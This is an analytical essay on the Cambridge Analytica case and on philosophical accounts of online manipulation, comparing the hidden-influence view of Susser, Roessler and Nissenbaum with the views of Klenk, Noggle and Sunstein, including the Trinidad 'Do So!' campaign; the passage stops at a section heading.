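# Cambridge Analytica and the philosophy of online manipulation

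## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and why did philosophers take it up?

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked on United States election campaigns from 2014 to 2016 and filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. It was the American arm of SCL, a British group that had run election campaigns in several countries and done military work. Cambridge Analytica sold psychographic profiling (inferring people's personality traits from data to choose messages for them) and microtargeting (sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them). In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former research director at SCL, told a British newspaper that Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles for this purpose.

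A year later Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who work on the ethics of technology, used the firm as a leading example in two papers on online manipulation. Discussion of the case has tended not to separate the questions of whether the firm's practices were manipulative, whether they worked, and whom they wronged. The answers all depend on what the firm did, and much of what people remember of its work comes from its own sales pitch.

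### The quiz and the voter file

The most detailed account of the data operation is in *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 decision of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written by Commissioner Noah Phillips. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the Commission treated the alleged facts as undisputed and no court tested them.

In late 2013 or early 2014, by that account, the firm learned of research at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. Researchers there had found that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict their scores on five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, tried to get the database behind this work from Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers. *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (Grassegger 2016) reports that Kosinski looked up the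 company Kogan was acting for, found that it specialised in influencing elections, and broke off contact.

Kogan built a substitute from a Facebook app he already had. Facebook had long let apps collect data from their users' friends as well as from the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced an end to this but gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable. He turned the old research app into a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife", and in June 2014 his new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL.

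A survey company recruited American Facebook users that summer, and each received a few dollars for answering questions and letting the app read their Facebook data. Kogan used the answers and likes to train an algorithm that could estimate personality from likes alone. This let him score the users' friends, who had not answered the questions. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. The partners then matched the scored people to American voter records, which linked each matched person's personality estimate to a real name and address. Phillips noted that the project would have had little value to the firm without that match.

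About half of the survey participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the firm and Kogan added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app collected each user's Facebook ID anyway, and the FTC found the firm liable for deceiving participants about this. The FTC did not decide whether anyone later misled or manipulated voters.

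The reported totals differ because they cover different groups of people. Phillips gave figures of 250,000 to 270,000 American quiz-takers and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook estimated up to 87 million people worldwide. SCL received data on about 30 million registered American voters.

### What Nix claimed and what Wylie alleged

Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, described the firm's product at the Concordia Summit in New York on 19 September 2016, seven weeks before the presidential election. He said the firm had profiled 220 million people and could "predict the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". He considered it ridiculous for campaigns to send one message to all women or all African Americans.

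Nix used gun rights to illustrate how a personality profile could shape a message. The advertisement for voters high in neuroticism and conscientiousness showed a burglar's hand smashing a window and presented the gun as an insurance policy. The one for voters low in openness and high in agreeableness showed a man and a child out shooting at sunset, an appeal to tradition and family. Both advertisements supported gun rights but appealed to different motives. This is the clearest illustration of what the firm meant by psychographic targeting, but it comes from a slide in a sales talk and does not establish that any voter received either advertisement.

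Wylie described the same operation as an abuse. He told The Observer that the firm had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". In his evidence to Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2018), he objected to "military-style information operations" in any democratic process. He also described Cambridge Analytica as little more than a brand, with no employees of its own, whose work was done by SCL's staff. Wylie was well placed to know how the models were built, but less so to know what happened in 2016, since he told Nix in July 2014 that he wanted to leave and wound down his work around that year's midterm elections.

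Nix and Wylie had opposite reasons for speaking, but both presented the method as powerful. Several people who had dealt with the firm did not describe it that way. Staff on Ben Carson's presidential campaign, a client in the Republican primaries, came away thinking the firm was "at best in over its head and at worst a sham" (Kroll 2018). A client quoted by Grassegger found the firm's embedded staff unnecessary but its voter modelling excellent. Brittany Kaiser, a former employee, said in an interview reproduced in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant* that the personality surveys did feed into the firm's models, though less than some people had claimed.

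### What investigators established

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had the best access to the evidence. Its investigators examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to try to reconstruct how the firm had processed its data. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the results to Parliament in October 2020 in a letter closing the investigation.

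SCL had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. Denham thought this was probably an exaggeration. An inventory from September 2015 listed commercial and electoral records on 100 to 160 million people, but personality data on only 30 million, with ten data points each. Any personality profiles for the rest of Nix's 220 million must have been extrapolated from other records.

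SCL's analysts used ordinary data science methods. They downloaded free, widely used machine-learning software and tested different models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but Denham judged that their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Staff had doubts too, and some worried about the gap between what the company's leaders were telling the public and what the analysts were doing.

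According to Denham's letter, SCL merged Kogan's data into its larger voter database, scored people for partisanship and other attributes, and grouped similar voters as possible targets for advertising. Denham understood that campaigns had used at least some of the data, and suspected that it was used in the 2016 presidential race. But she could not determine from the digital evidence whether any particular part of a campaign had used it. She ruled out its use in the Brexit referendum because the data Kogan shared with SCL concerned American voters.

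The penalties that followed were mostly for the handling of data. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and agreed to a $5 billion civil penalty in the United States, where the FTC charged it with deceiving users about their control over their information. Nix and Kogan settled with the FTC and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Britain also banned Nix from serving as a company director for seven years. No regulator determined whether the advertising had changed anyone's vote.

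### Did psychological targeting work?

When the scandal broke, the best-known field evidence on psychological targeting came from three experiments by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). The experiments were unconnected to Cambridge Analytica and concerned consumer products, which the researchers chose because they considered them ethically uncontroversial.

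Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the team targeted them by the pages they liked. The team used a database that paired millions of people's likes with their questionnaire scores to find pages typical of high or low scorers on a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. In two of the experiments, they wrote advertisements to suit each end of the trait and showed both kinds to both audiences. In the third, they took an audience they already knew to be introverted and compared the company's usual advertisement with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?").

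| Product | Trait | People reached | Purchases or installs | Odds of buying or installing, tailored against other ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 390 | 1.54 times higher |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 500 | 1.31 times higher |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 1,837 | 1.15 times higher |

The relative gains were respectable, but the absolute gains were tiny. In the beauty campaign, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing a matching advertisement, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the crossword campaign, the extra installs came mainly from people low in openness.

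In a 2018 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Within any audience, its delivery system selects the users who seem most likely to respond to a given advertisement, so two advertisements aimed at the same introverts may reach different introverts. Showing both kinds of advertisement to both audiences rules out the possibility that one kind was simply better, but the results could still reflect differences in who saw each advertisement. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to explain their results.

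A study described in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) used simulations and a live campaign to argue that online platforms' own tools for comparing advertisements do not support causal conclusions the way a randomised experiment does.

Even if the 2017 results are sound, buying cosmetics is very different from choosing a president. Later researchers studied political advertisements. The experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* build on a finding that people rate such advertisements as more persuasive when they fit the reader's personality. This is closer to the Cambridge Analytica case, but the ratings do not show whether the advertisements change votes.

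### Why the case drew philosophers

Privacy scholars had worried for years about what advertisers could do with personal data. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019), the concern was at first about commerce, and people looked for remedies mainly in privacy and consumer protection law. Reports in 2016 and 2017 then extended the concern to elections. Political campaigns could rent the same targeting tools as shops, and Cambridge Analytica became the notorious example. The paper argues that people may put up with some steering when they shop, but that their independence matters more when they make political decisions.

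The case also arose when the word "manipulation" was widely used without an agreed meaning. *Online Manipulation*, the longer paper by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), collects examples from the legal and media literature. One scholar called digital market manipulation "a form of persuasion", and others wrote of persuasive communication that manipulates. Since most people think persuasion is acceptable, this usage made it hard to say what was wrong with manipulation. Philosophers also disagreed about what manipulation was. Some took it to be influence that bypasses reason, others pressure milder than coercion, and others trickery.

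Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. They use "influence" neutrally, for any attempt to change what someone thinks, feels or does. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work later. She can point out that customers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts will bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, which means influencing people openly by giving them reasons or incentives they can weigh. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. The staff know what she is doing in each case, so none of these is manipulation.

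They applied this idea to three cases, one each from the market, the workplace and politics. The market case came from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in May 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could target those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not a tool for targeting advertisements, but it did not deny that it had the ability.

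The workplace case was Uber, which treats its drivers as independent contractors and so cannot order them to stay on the road. Instead, it prompted them to keep driving. When a driver tried to log off, the app might show a message that demand was very high nearby, or that another $10 would bring the day's earnings to $330. The target was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of one. The app also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, so that carrying on took less effort than stopping. These features all changed the choice architecture, the context in which people are presented with options.

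Cambridge Analytica was the authors' political example, and the one in which the facts were most in doubt. They acknowledged piecing the story together from press reports full of contradictions and denials. They thought it unlikely that the firm had swung the election, and did not think their argument required it to have done so. But they also wrote that the firm's efforts worked "at some level" and that this "seems incontrovertible". That was too strong in 2019, when the best evidence came from advertisements for cosmetics and puzzle games, and the ICO's findings a year later did not support it.

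Writers soon began to cite the case and the theory together. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020), a survey of the field, covers political manipulation on social media in a few lines. One sentence gives Cambridge Analytica as the example of steering voters and cites Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum for the harm to individual autonomy. Müller says only that such influence may do this harm "if successful", a condition that is easy to miss.

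## What makes targeted influence manipulative?

Susser and colleagues argue that coercion and rational persuasion, though morally close to opposites, both work through the target's own conscious decision-making. A car salesman who works late because his manager threatened to sack him can explain afterwards why he did it, and so can a colleague who stayed for the overtime pay. Susser and colleagues write that a coerced person "feels used", whereas a manipulated person "feels played". A manipulator interferes with the target's decision-making unnoticed, so a target who finds out later cannot fully explain why they acted as they did.

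On this hidden-influence account, to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions covertly and intentionally. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it. In the shorter of their two papers, Susser and colleagues add that the target also could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The influence must be intentional because everyone takes for granted that they live among influences nobody planned. People do not expect someone to be secretly arranging their surroundings, as in *The Truman Show*, and Susser and colleagues think they should not have to.

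Deception is one way to do this. If the manager threatens to sack her staff but has no authority to do so, they know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how. True statements can work just as well. Someone arguing with a partner who still feels guilty about last week can try to wear the partner down by slipping an accurate mention of it into the conversation.

Nudges are a harder case. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing financial incentives. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a decision-making vulnerability, meaning a bias, emotion, trait or circumstance through which someone can steer a person's choices. A nutrition label meets neither condition, but a cafeteria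 that puts salads at eye level plausibly meets both, since people tend to take what is in front of them without thinking about who put it there. The cafeteria may still be justified, because Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always carries a harm but that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it.

### Why awareness is the test

Many philosophers instead define manipulation in terms of reason. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. On his theory, a manipulator moves them away from these ideals. Susser and colleagues reply with two stories about martinis.

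Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Your friends, who do not want to drink alone, keep putting excellent martinis in front of you until you drink one. The authors deny that this is manipulation. If you could not resist, your friends coerced you. If you could have resisted, you acted on bad reasons, but you knew what your friends were doing and the choice was yours.

In the other story, you plan an evening of drinking even though you agree it is a bad idea. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where they expect you to see them. You read the articles, suspect nothing and stay sober. The authors think your friends have manipulated you, even though you reasoned from true information to a decision you approve of. The test therefore has to be whether someone was aware of the influence, not whether they reasoned well,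 because a person who knows about an influence can weigh it or resist it like anything else that bears on the decision.

The verdict on the articles is the more debatable of the two. People often post things online hoping that a particular friend will read them, and not everyone would feel manipulated on finding out. But the argument depends on this verdict, because without it the stories show only that bad reasoning is not enough for manipulation and leave open whether good reasoning rules it out.

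In his earlier work, Sunstein doubted that anyone could specify exactly what the target has to be aware of. When a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues answer that reliable assumptions are enough, and most smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop and are appealing to fear and disgust. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the assumption would be false and the influence hidden.

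### Manipulative practices and the weaknesses they exploit

Manipulation, like deception, depends partly on what happens in the target's mind. Someone can lie without affecting what anyone believes, but whether they have deceived anyone depends on what the other person came to believe. Similarly, an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if it affects the target's decision-making, even if it doesn't change the decision. A voter who would have chosen the same candidate anyway can still be manipulated if a hidden influence interfered with how she decided. But evidence of how she decided is hard to obtain.

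Susser and colleagues therefore turn from manipulation to manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices have three distinguishing features: they are hidden, they exploit vulnerabilities, and they are targeted.

These marks have different standing in the two papers. *Online Manipulation*, the longer one, treats only hiddenness as strictly necessary. Exploiting a vulnerability is a means of influencing someone secretly, and targeting makes matters worse because a strategy fitted to one person's weaknesses is more likely to work. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* has a fuller definition, in which manipulators influence people "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". The difference matters for the friends who shared the articles, because they certainly hid their plan,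 but it is doubtful that a sensible concern about one's weight is a weakness. It would qualify if any fact that makes a person easier to steer counted as a vulnerability, but then the requirement would exclude very little.

They distinguish several kinds of vulnerability. All human beings share some because they have bodies. Structural vulnerabilities come from belonging to a group, as when someone is poor or faces discrimination because of their gender. Individual ones come from a person's own history, circumstances, personality or habits. They point out that these kinds can compound one another: many communities of colour in the United States live under closer surveillance than white communities, which leaves more information about their members' individual vulnerabilities for others to use.

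Data collection matters most for exploiting individual weaknesses. A billboard or television advertisement has to work on weaknesses that nearly everyone has, because the advertiser knows little about who is looking. The philosopher Joel Rudinow observed in 1978 that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves, so few would-be manipulators know enough about enough people to exploit them. Susser and colleagues think technology has removed that obstacle. A platform can record what someone looks at and when, compare it with the behaviour of millions of others, and infer things the person has never noticed. It can then change what it shows them, or send a message when they are most likely to give in. Disclosing little offers little protection, since Kogan's quiz also collected data about the friends of people who took it.

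### The verdicts on Facebook, Uber and Cambridge Analytica

Susser and colleagues find the Facebook case the clearest. Advertising to teenagers at moments when they feel like failures would have all three marks, since few of them would know why a particular advertisement had appeared just then. The researchers call this "manipulative beyond any doubt", though they leave open whether Facebook did it.

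They find only some of Uber's practices clearly manipulative. The company showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predictions, so a driver could set off for an area that was not yet busy. They consider this misleading and therefore manipulative. Lining up the next ride before the current one ended was not obviously manipulative, because drivers could see what was happening even if they felt rushed. Their view is that messages urging drivers to carry on to an arbitrary earnings target were not manipulative either, because the messages were neither hidden nor closely targeted. Their judgment would be different if Uber secretly set the target to match a driver's unpaid bills.

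These verdicts show that the test does not condemn a practice just because it looks unpleasant. They also show how much it leaves out, since a tired driver might reasonably object more to the pressure than to the maps. The paper accepts that practices it does not call manipulative may be wrong for other reasons.

They conclude that Cambridge Analytica's practices were manipulative because the firm set out to frame political messages around each voter's weaknesses, and voters had little chance of knowing that anyone had tailored the advertisements or how. As evidence, they write that "by its own account" the firm tried to target voters' "inner demons", but the phrase "inner demons" is Wylie's, and he was by then denouncing the firm. The verdict therefore rests on a former insider's accusation and on Nix's sales talk. They also write that "we know" the firm engaged in these practices, which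 is more than Denham could later establish. It is safer to say that if the firm did what Nix and Wylie described, it engaged in a manipulative practice.

Susser and colleagues say that this verdict does not depend on proof that the advertisements worked. That is mostly right, because it rests on what a reasonable person should have expected, not on what happened. But what it is reasonable to expect depends on whether the method is any good. A campaign that chose its messages by horoscope would be trying to exploit voters' personalities, and no reasonable person would expect it to succeed. If the firm's models were as weak as Denham suspected, a picture of a burglar might still play on the fears of a voter whose profile was wrong, but the profile would have contributed nothing.

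What the firm would have been hiding also matters. Anyone who saw the burglar could tell that it was a political advertisement meant to frighten them, but not why it had reached them and not their neighbour. By the paper's standard for cigarette packets, this is hidden only if it defeats an assumption that voters reasonably make. In 2016, few people would have guessed that a campaign had estimated their neuroticism. As more people come to expect this, the targeting becomes less hidden, but the advertisement is still as frightening.

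### Can manipulation happen in the open?

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation. He takes one of his counterexamples from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Many people would call this manipulation, even though Mike hides nothing.

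Susser and colleagues had already considered Barnhill's guilt trips, and they treat them the same way as the example of the parade of martinis. Either Janice could not resist Mike's guilt trip, in which case he coerced her, or she could have resisted but acted on bad reasons. Susser and colleagues also suspect that in many such cases the manipulator is trying to hide the strategy and doing it badly.

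Klenk's own example is harder to answer in this way. Zaire is an expert in online targeting who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway. Nobody has coerced her, and it is odd to say that she acted on a bad reason, since she does not regard the advertisements as a reason for anything. One could reply that something remains hidden from her, because knowing how targeting works is different from noticing its effect on one's feelings at the time. But if that is enough for an influence to be hidden, the influence of much ordinary, openly labelled advertising is hidden too.

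Klenk gives another argument that manipulation does not have to be hidden. Suppose a car salesman slyly appeals to a buyer's pride to sell him a more expensive model, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation had to be hidden, this would not be manipulation, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done with a more gullible customer. Whether he is a manipulator would depend on the customer's alertness, or even on luck. Klenk thinks this view also makes people more likely to blame victims for not noticing, and governments more likely to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

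Much of this argument does not apply to the view it criticizes. The distinction between manipulation and manipulative practices was drawn for cases like the salesman's, whose practice was manipulative although his attempt failed. Klenk considers whether the hidden-influence account could retreat to *attempted* hidden influence, but says that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this. In the sentence he relies on, they say only that a manipulator has *succeeded* when the target is unaware, and in the same paragraph they write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". They also do not leave people to protect themselves. They want limits on data collection, and they doubt that privacy notices can provide the needed protection.

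The examples still hold despite this reply, because Mike and the advertisers who pursued Zaire may never have tried to hide anything.

### Influence that disregards reasons

Klenk proposes to define manipulation by what the manipulator fails to care about. On his careless-influence account, someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by some method.
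2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method, not the result. A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use whatever trick works fastest. The parent cares about the child's reasons but not about showing them to the child, so the trick counts as manipulation. Klenk suspects that such tricks are often permissible, because he does not treat "manipulation" as a term of blame.

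Klenk needs that qualification because his definition covers many ordinary sales, and he allows that it may cover coercion as well. A critic who called Cambridge Analytica manipulative in this sense would therefore need a further argument to show that it did something wrong. Janice's father is also a less clear case of manipulation than Klenk suggests. Her parents' fear is arguably a reason for her not to go, and Mike is telling her about it. He manipulates her only if he would have said the same thing whether or not it revealed a reason.

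In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renamed this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan carefully. He now defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. He also replaced intention with function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any one designer meant to trap them. He puts microtargeting in the same category. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the hidden influence, and that person can be hard to find in a large company.

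Two books from 2025 also reject the idea that manipulation must be hidden. One of them, Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), counts nagging and emotional blackmail as manipulation, along with gaslighting and misdirection. It defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. A person can make a mistake knowingly, as when she gives in to nagging against her better judgement. This definition would seem to reverse both martini verdicts, because the friends with the tray lead you into a mistake and the friends with the articles help you avoid one. Noggle also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), whose 2026 revision calls the hidden-influence view "especially influential" but objects that peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are hard not to notice.

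In his book *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein uses Cambridge Analytica as an opening example and says that there may be no single definition that covers everything. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he defines it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He writes that many cases involve trickery or covert influence, which implies that others do not. Yet in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he called manipulation "a form of trickery". To illustrate, he told the interviewer that he had worked on the book for fifteen years, and that if people disliked it he did not know how he would cope, with two children and two dogs. Nothing about this appeal was hidden, so it fits his written definition better than his spoken one.

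### An advertisement that admits its targeting

The practical difference between the accounts is easiest to see in an advertisement that discloses its targeting. Suppose a gun-rights campaign sends a voter the picture of the burglar's hand with the caption "You are seeing this because your profile suggests that you are anxious."

On the hidden-influence account, whether the advertisement is manipulative depends on how much the voter now understands. Susser and colleagues warn that merely telling people they are targets does not neutralise manipulation. People also need to know who is targeting them, how and why. The voter does not learn from this label that the campaign chose the burglar because such pictures move anxious people, or that it sent a calmer neighbour the father and son at sunset. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, so they could call the advertisement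 less manipulative than an unlabelled one. If the label explained everything and the voter read and understood it, the campaign would not be manipulating her at all. The advertisement would still be targeted and would still exploit her anxiety, but if it changed her mind, they would have to say that she had acted on a bad reason. If the campaign printed the full explanation in tiny grey type and counted on nobody reading it, it would again be trying to hide its influence.

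For Klenk, whether the advertisement is manipulative depends very little on the label and mainly on why the campaign chose the picture of the burglar. If the campaign chose it because it worked on anxious people, and would have used a different picture had that worked better, the advertisement is manipulative however full the label. But if the campaign chose it to show people on a street with many burglaries that they had a reason to protect themselves, the advertisement is not manipulative, even without a label.

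There is some evidence that openness protects people less than the hidden-influence account suggests. In the experiments on microtargeted political advertisements described earlier, a warning did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of targeting. This evidence is not decisive, because a short warning provides much less understanding than Susser and colleagues ask for, and an influence can be effective without being manipulative. But it does make the Zaire example seem more realistic.

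Susser and colleagues would also condemn some influence that Klenk might not. They imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. They would call this manipulative even if every word of the advertisement were true. Klenk would first ask whether the psychiatrist chose those hours because people can best see then that they need help, or merely because they are least able to say no.

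## Who is wronged, the voter or the electorate?

Susser and colleagues begin with the voter. Manipulation may cost people money or lead them to act against their own interests in other ways, but in their view the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices.

Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into two conditions. The competency condition is that a person can deliberate, form an intention and act on it. The authenticity condition is that she could examine her motives and endorse them as her own. They mean these conditions to describe ordinary people, so emotions count as part of deliberation and nobody has to reflect on every step. She only needs to be able to give a rough account of reasons she accepts if someone asks why she acted. She also doesn't have to decide in isolation. Other people teach her to deliberate and provide the options she chooses from, although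 they can also narrow those options, as when adults tell girls that women are better suited to careers other than medicine. Susser and colleagues treat such stereotypes as a separate problem, because online manipulation targets particular people and it is easy to see who benefits.

Hidden influence interferes with both conditions. Suppose an advertiser makes an advertisement look like a news article. A reader who takes it for reporting deliberates badly because she does not judge it as she would a sales pitch. If she buys the product because she "read that it works", she would probably disown that reason on learning who wrote the article. Manipulators can thus lead people towards ends they did not choose, for reasons they would not accept as their own.

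Because the harm is to the process of deciding, it does not depend on the result. A manipulator harms even a voter who would have voted the same way anyway, or a target who benefits. Susser and colleagues imagine someone secretly steering a man into eating better and working harder. He is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. They compare him to someone who is pleased but suspicious when a lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. Still, they would allow manipulating someone when it is the only way to save a life.

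Autonomy, they write, "is writ small what democracy is writ large", since both are forms of self-government. Elections matter because they register decisions that citizens have made for themselves, and an election doesn't do this if a hidden influence shaped those decisions. The argument is convincing for an imaginary election in which manipulators controlled every vote. It is less clear what follows when manipulators affect one vote in a hundred, or whether people whom nobody manipulated have any complaint about the result.

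### Manipulation without a loss of autonomy

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation has to reduce anyone's autonomy. They accuse Susser and colleagues of treating lost autonomy as part of what "manipulation" means, when the two could at most be linked as a matter of fact. Part of their evidence is mistaken, because they misread a phrase about nutrition labels as part of the definition of manipulation. But the charge is fair, since Susser and colleagues do write that manipulation "always carries a harm" and trace that harm to autonomy.

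Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its inventor, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped them, and prompts users to think again. It does this partly based on what its algorithm treats as good reasons, such as reasons to eat healthier food. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon instead. She has thought about these changes and approves of them, so she seems autonomous. Yet Klenk and Hancock feel that the app has an "overpowering and illegitimate influence" on her, and conclude that it manipulates her.

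A defender of the hidden-influence account can deny this. Cordula adopted the app knowingly, and its purpose is to change how she lives. If she understands how it does so, it does not manipulate her, even if what happens with the friends is sad. If she does not know that the algorithm has a built-in standard for what counts as a good reason, the app may be manipulating her. But then it is also less clear that she is autonomous, because she thinks she is discovering her own values when she is partly absorbing someone else's.

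Susser and colleagues themselves provide a better counterexample in their story of the martinis and the calorie articles. The person who stays sober after reading the articles can say why, and approves of the reason. By their own modest standard that looks like an autonomous decision, yet they say the friends who planted the articles manipulated the reader. They could reply that anyone who discovered the plan would feel estranged from the decision, but some people would thank their friends instead.

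Klenk and Hancock also give an argument that does not rely on examples. When someone endorses a motive, manipulation may have influenced how she came to endorse it, at any earlier point. A theory that required this whole history to be free of manipulation would make autonomy far too hard to achieve. They conclude that researchers need to find out empirically when online technology reduces autonomy. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, also separates manipulation from loss of autonomy. Much of the automated selection of posts and advertisements has no identifiable manipulative intention behind it, so Graff proposes to explain what is wrong with it in terms of autonomy instead.

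### Using voters as a mere means

If a manipulative practice has no effect on how anyone decides, nobody loses any autonomy. Loss of autonomy therefore may not explain what Cambridge Analytica did wrong, because many people think the firm treated voters badly but nobody knows whether its methods worked. Jongepier and Wieland offer another explanation in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), based on Kant's idea that it is wrong to use a person as a mere means. Following the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, they hold that someone does this when they use another person without making that use conditional on the person's genuine consent. Their example is a fictional firm, Oxbridge Analytica, that profiles people's moral principles to help elect a fascist. A user called Frank sincerely agrees to this, but the firm never cared whether he did, so it still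 uses him as a mere means.

A political party that tricks voters shows that it does not care whether they consent to giving it their votes. In an example that Jongepier and Wieland borrow, a politician tells Alice, who dislikes immigrants, that he will curb immigration, and tells Bob, who is more progressive, that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. He may not have lied to either of them, but neither can tell what his priorities are. Jongepier and Wieland do not think that all microtargeting must be like this, but they doubt that parties will practise it respectfully and suggest that a ban may be justified.

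Their argument fits Nix's two gun advertisements less well, because both took the same side on the same issue. It fits the Facebook quiz much better, because the false promise to participants who had refused to share their data is a clear case of not caring about consent. But the promise wronged them as data subjects, whatever happened to them later as voters.

### The "Do So!" campaign

Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, think that looking for wronged individuals misses the main problem. Their leading example is the 2010 general election in Trinidad and Tobago, held years before Kogan's quiz. They attribute the campaign to Cambridge Analytica, but use that name to include its parent company, SCL.

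Party support in Trinidad and Tobago largely follows ethnic lines. Indo-Caribbeans tend to support the United National Congress (UNC) and Afro-Caribbeans the People's National Movement (PNM), and neither group is a majority. In March 2010, Percy Villafana, an 81-year-old pensioner, crossed his arms in an X and refused to let the PNM prime minister, Patrick Manning, into his yard during a walkabout. This made Villafana a local sensation, according to the Trinidad Guardian. The crossed arms became the emblem of a protest called "Do So!", which spread on Facebook and through graffiti, billboards and music videos.

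Nix explained the plan in a sales presentation, part of which appears in the Netflix documentary *The Great Hack* (2019). The firm was working for the UNC and set out to make young people of both communities more apathetic. Its message avoided party politics: "Be part of the gang. Do something cool." The campaign's sign meant "I'm not going to vote". Nix said the firm knew young Afro-Caribbeans would stay at home, while young Indo-Caribbeans would enjoy the campaign but vote anyway because their parents told them to. He claimed a difference in turnout of "like 40%" among people aged 18 to 35, which "swung the election by about 6%", and said this was enough in a very close race.

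These figures are boasts by a man selling the firm's services. Stabroek News' *Digital deceptions* (2018) quotes the firm's claim on its website that it contributed to a "landslide victory" in the election that Nix called very close. In response to allegations of election manipulation, Nix said the campaign was a protest against political corruption and that the firm had never engaged in voter suppression.

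It is also unclear how spontaneous the movement was. Pham and colleagues describe a genuine protest that the firm amplified. Delić and Bassant, two journalists who worked from leaked emails, found references to a payment of $62,000 for SCL and another of $15,000 as a licence fee for "Do So". The licence fee suggests that the movement was not entirely spontaneous. Another report from the same investigation, Oštro's *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad*, says that Warner, a UNC politician and former FIFA vice-president, paid. It says only that the campaign "may have swayed" the election. According to Global Voices, most citizens at the time thought that Villafana's gesture had simply inspired the campaign.

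### How a few abstentions can change an election

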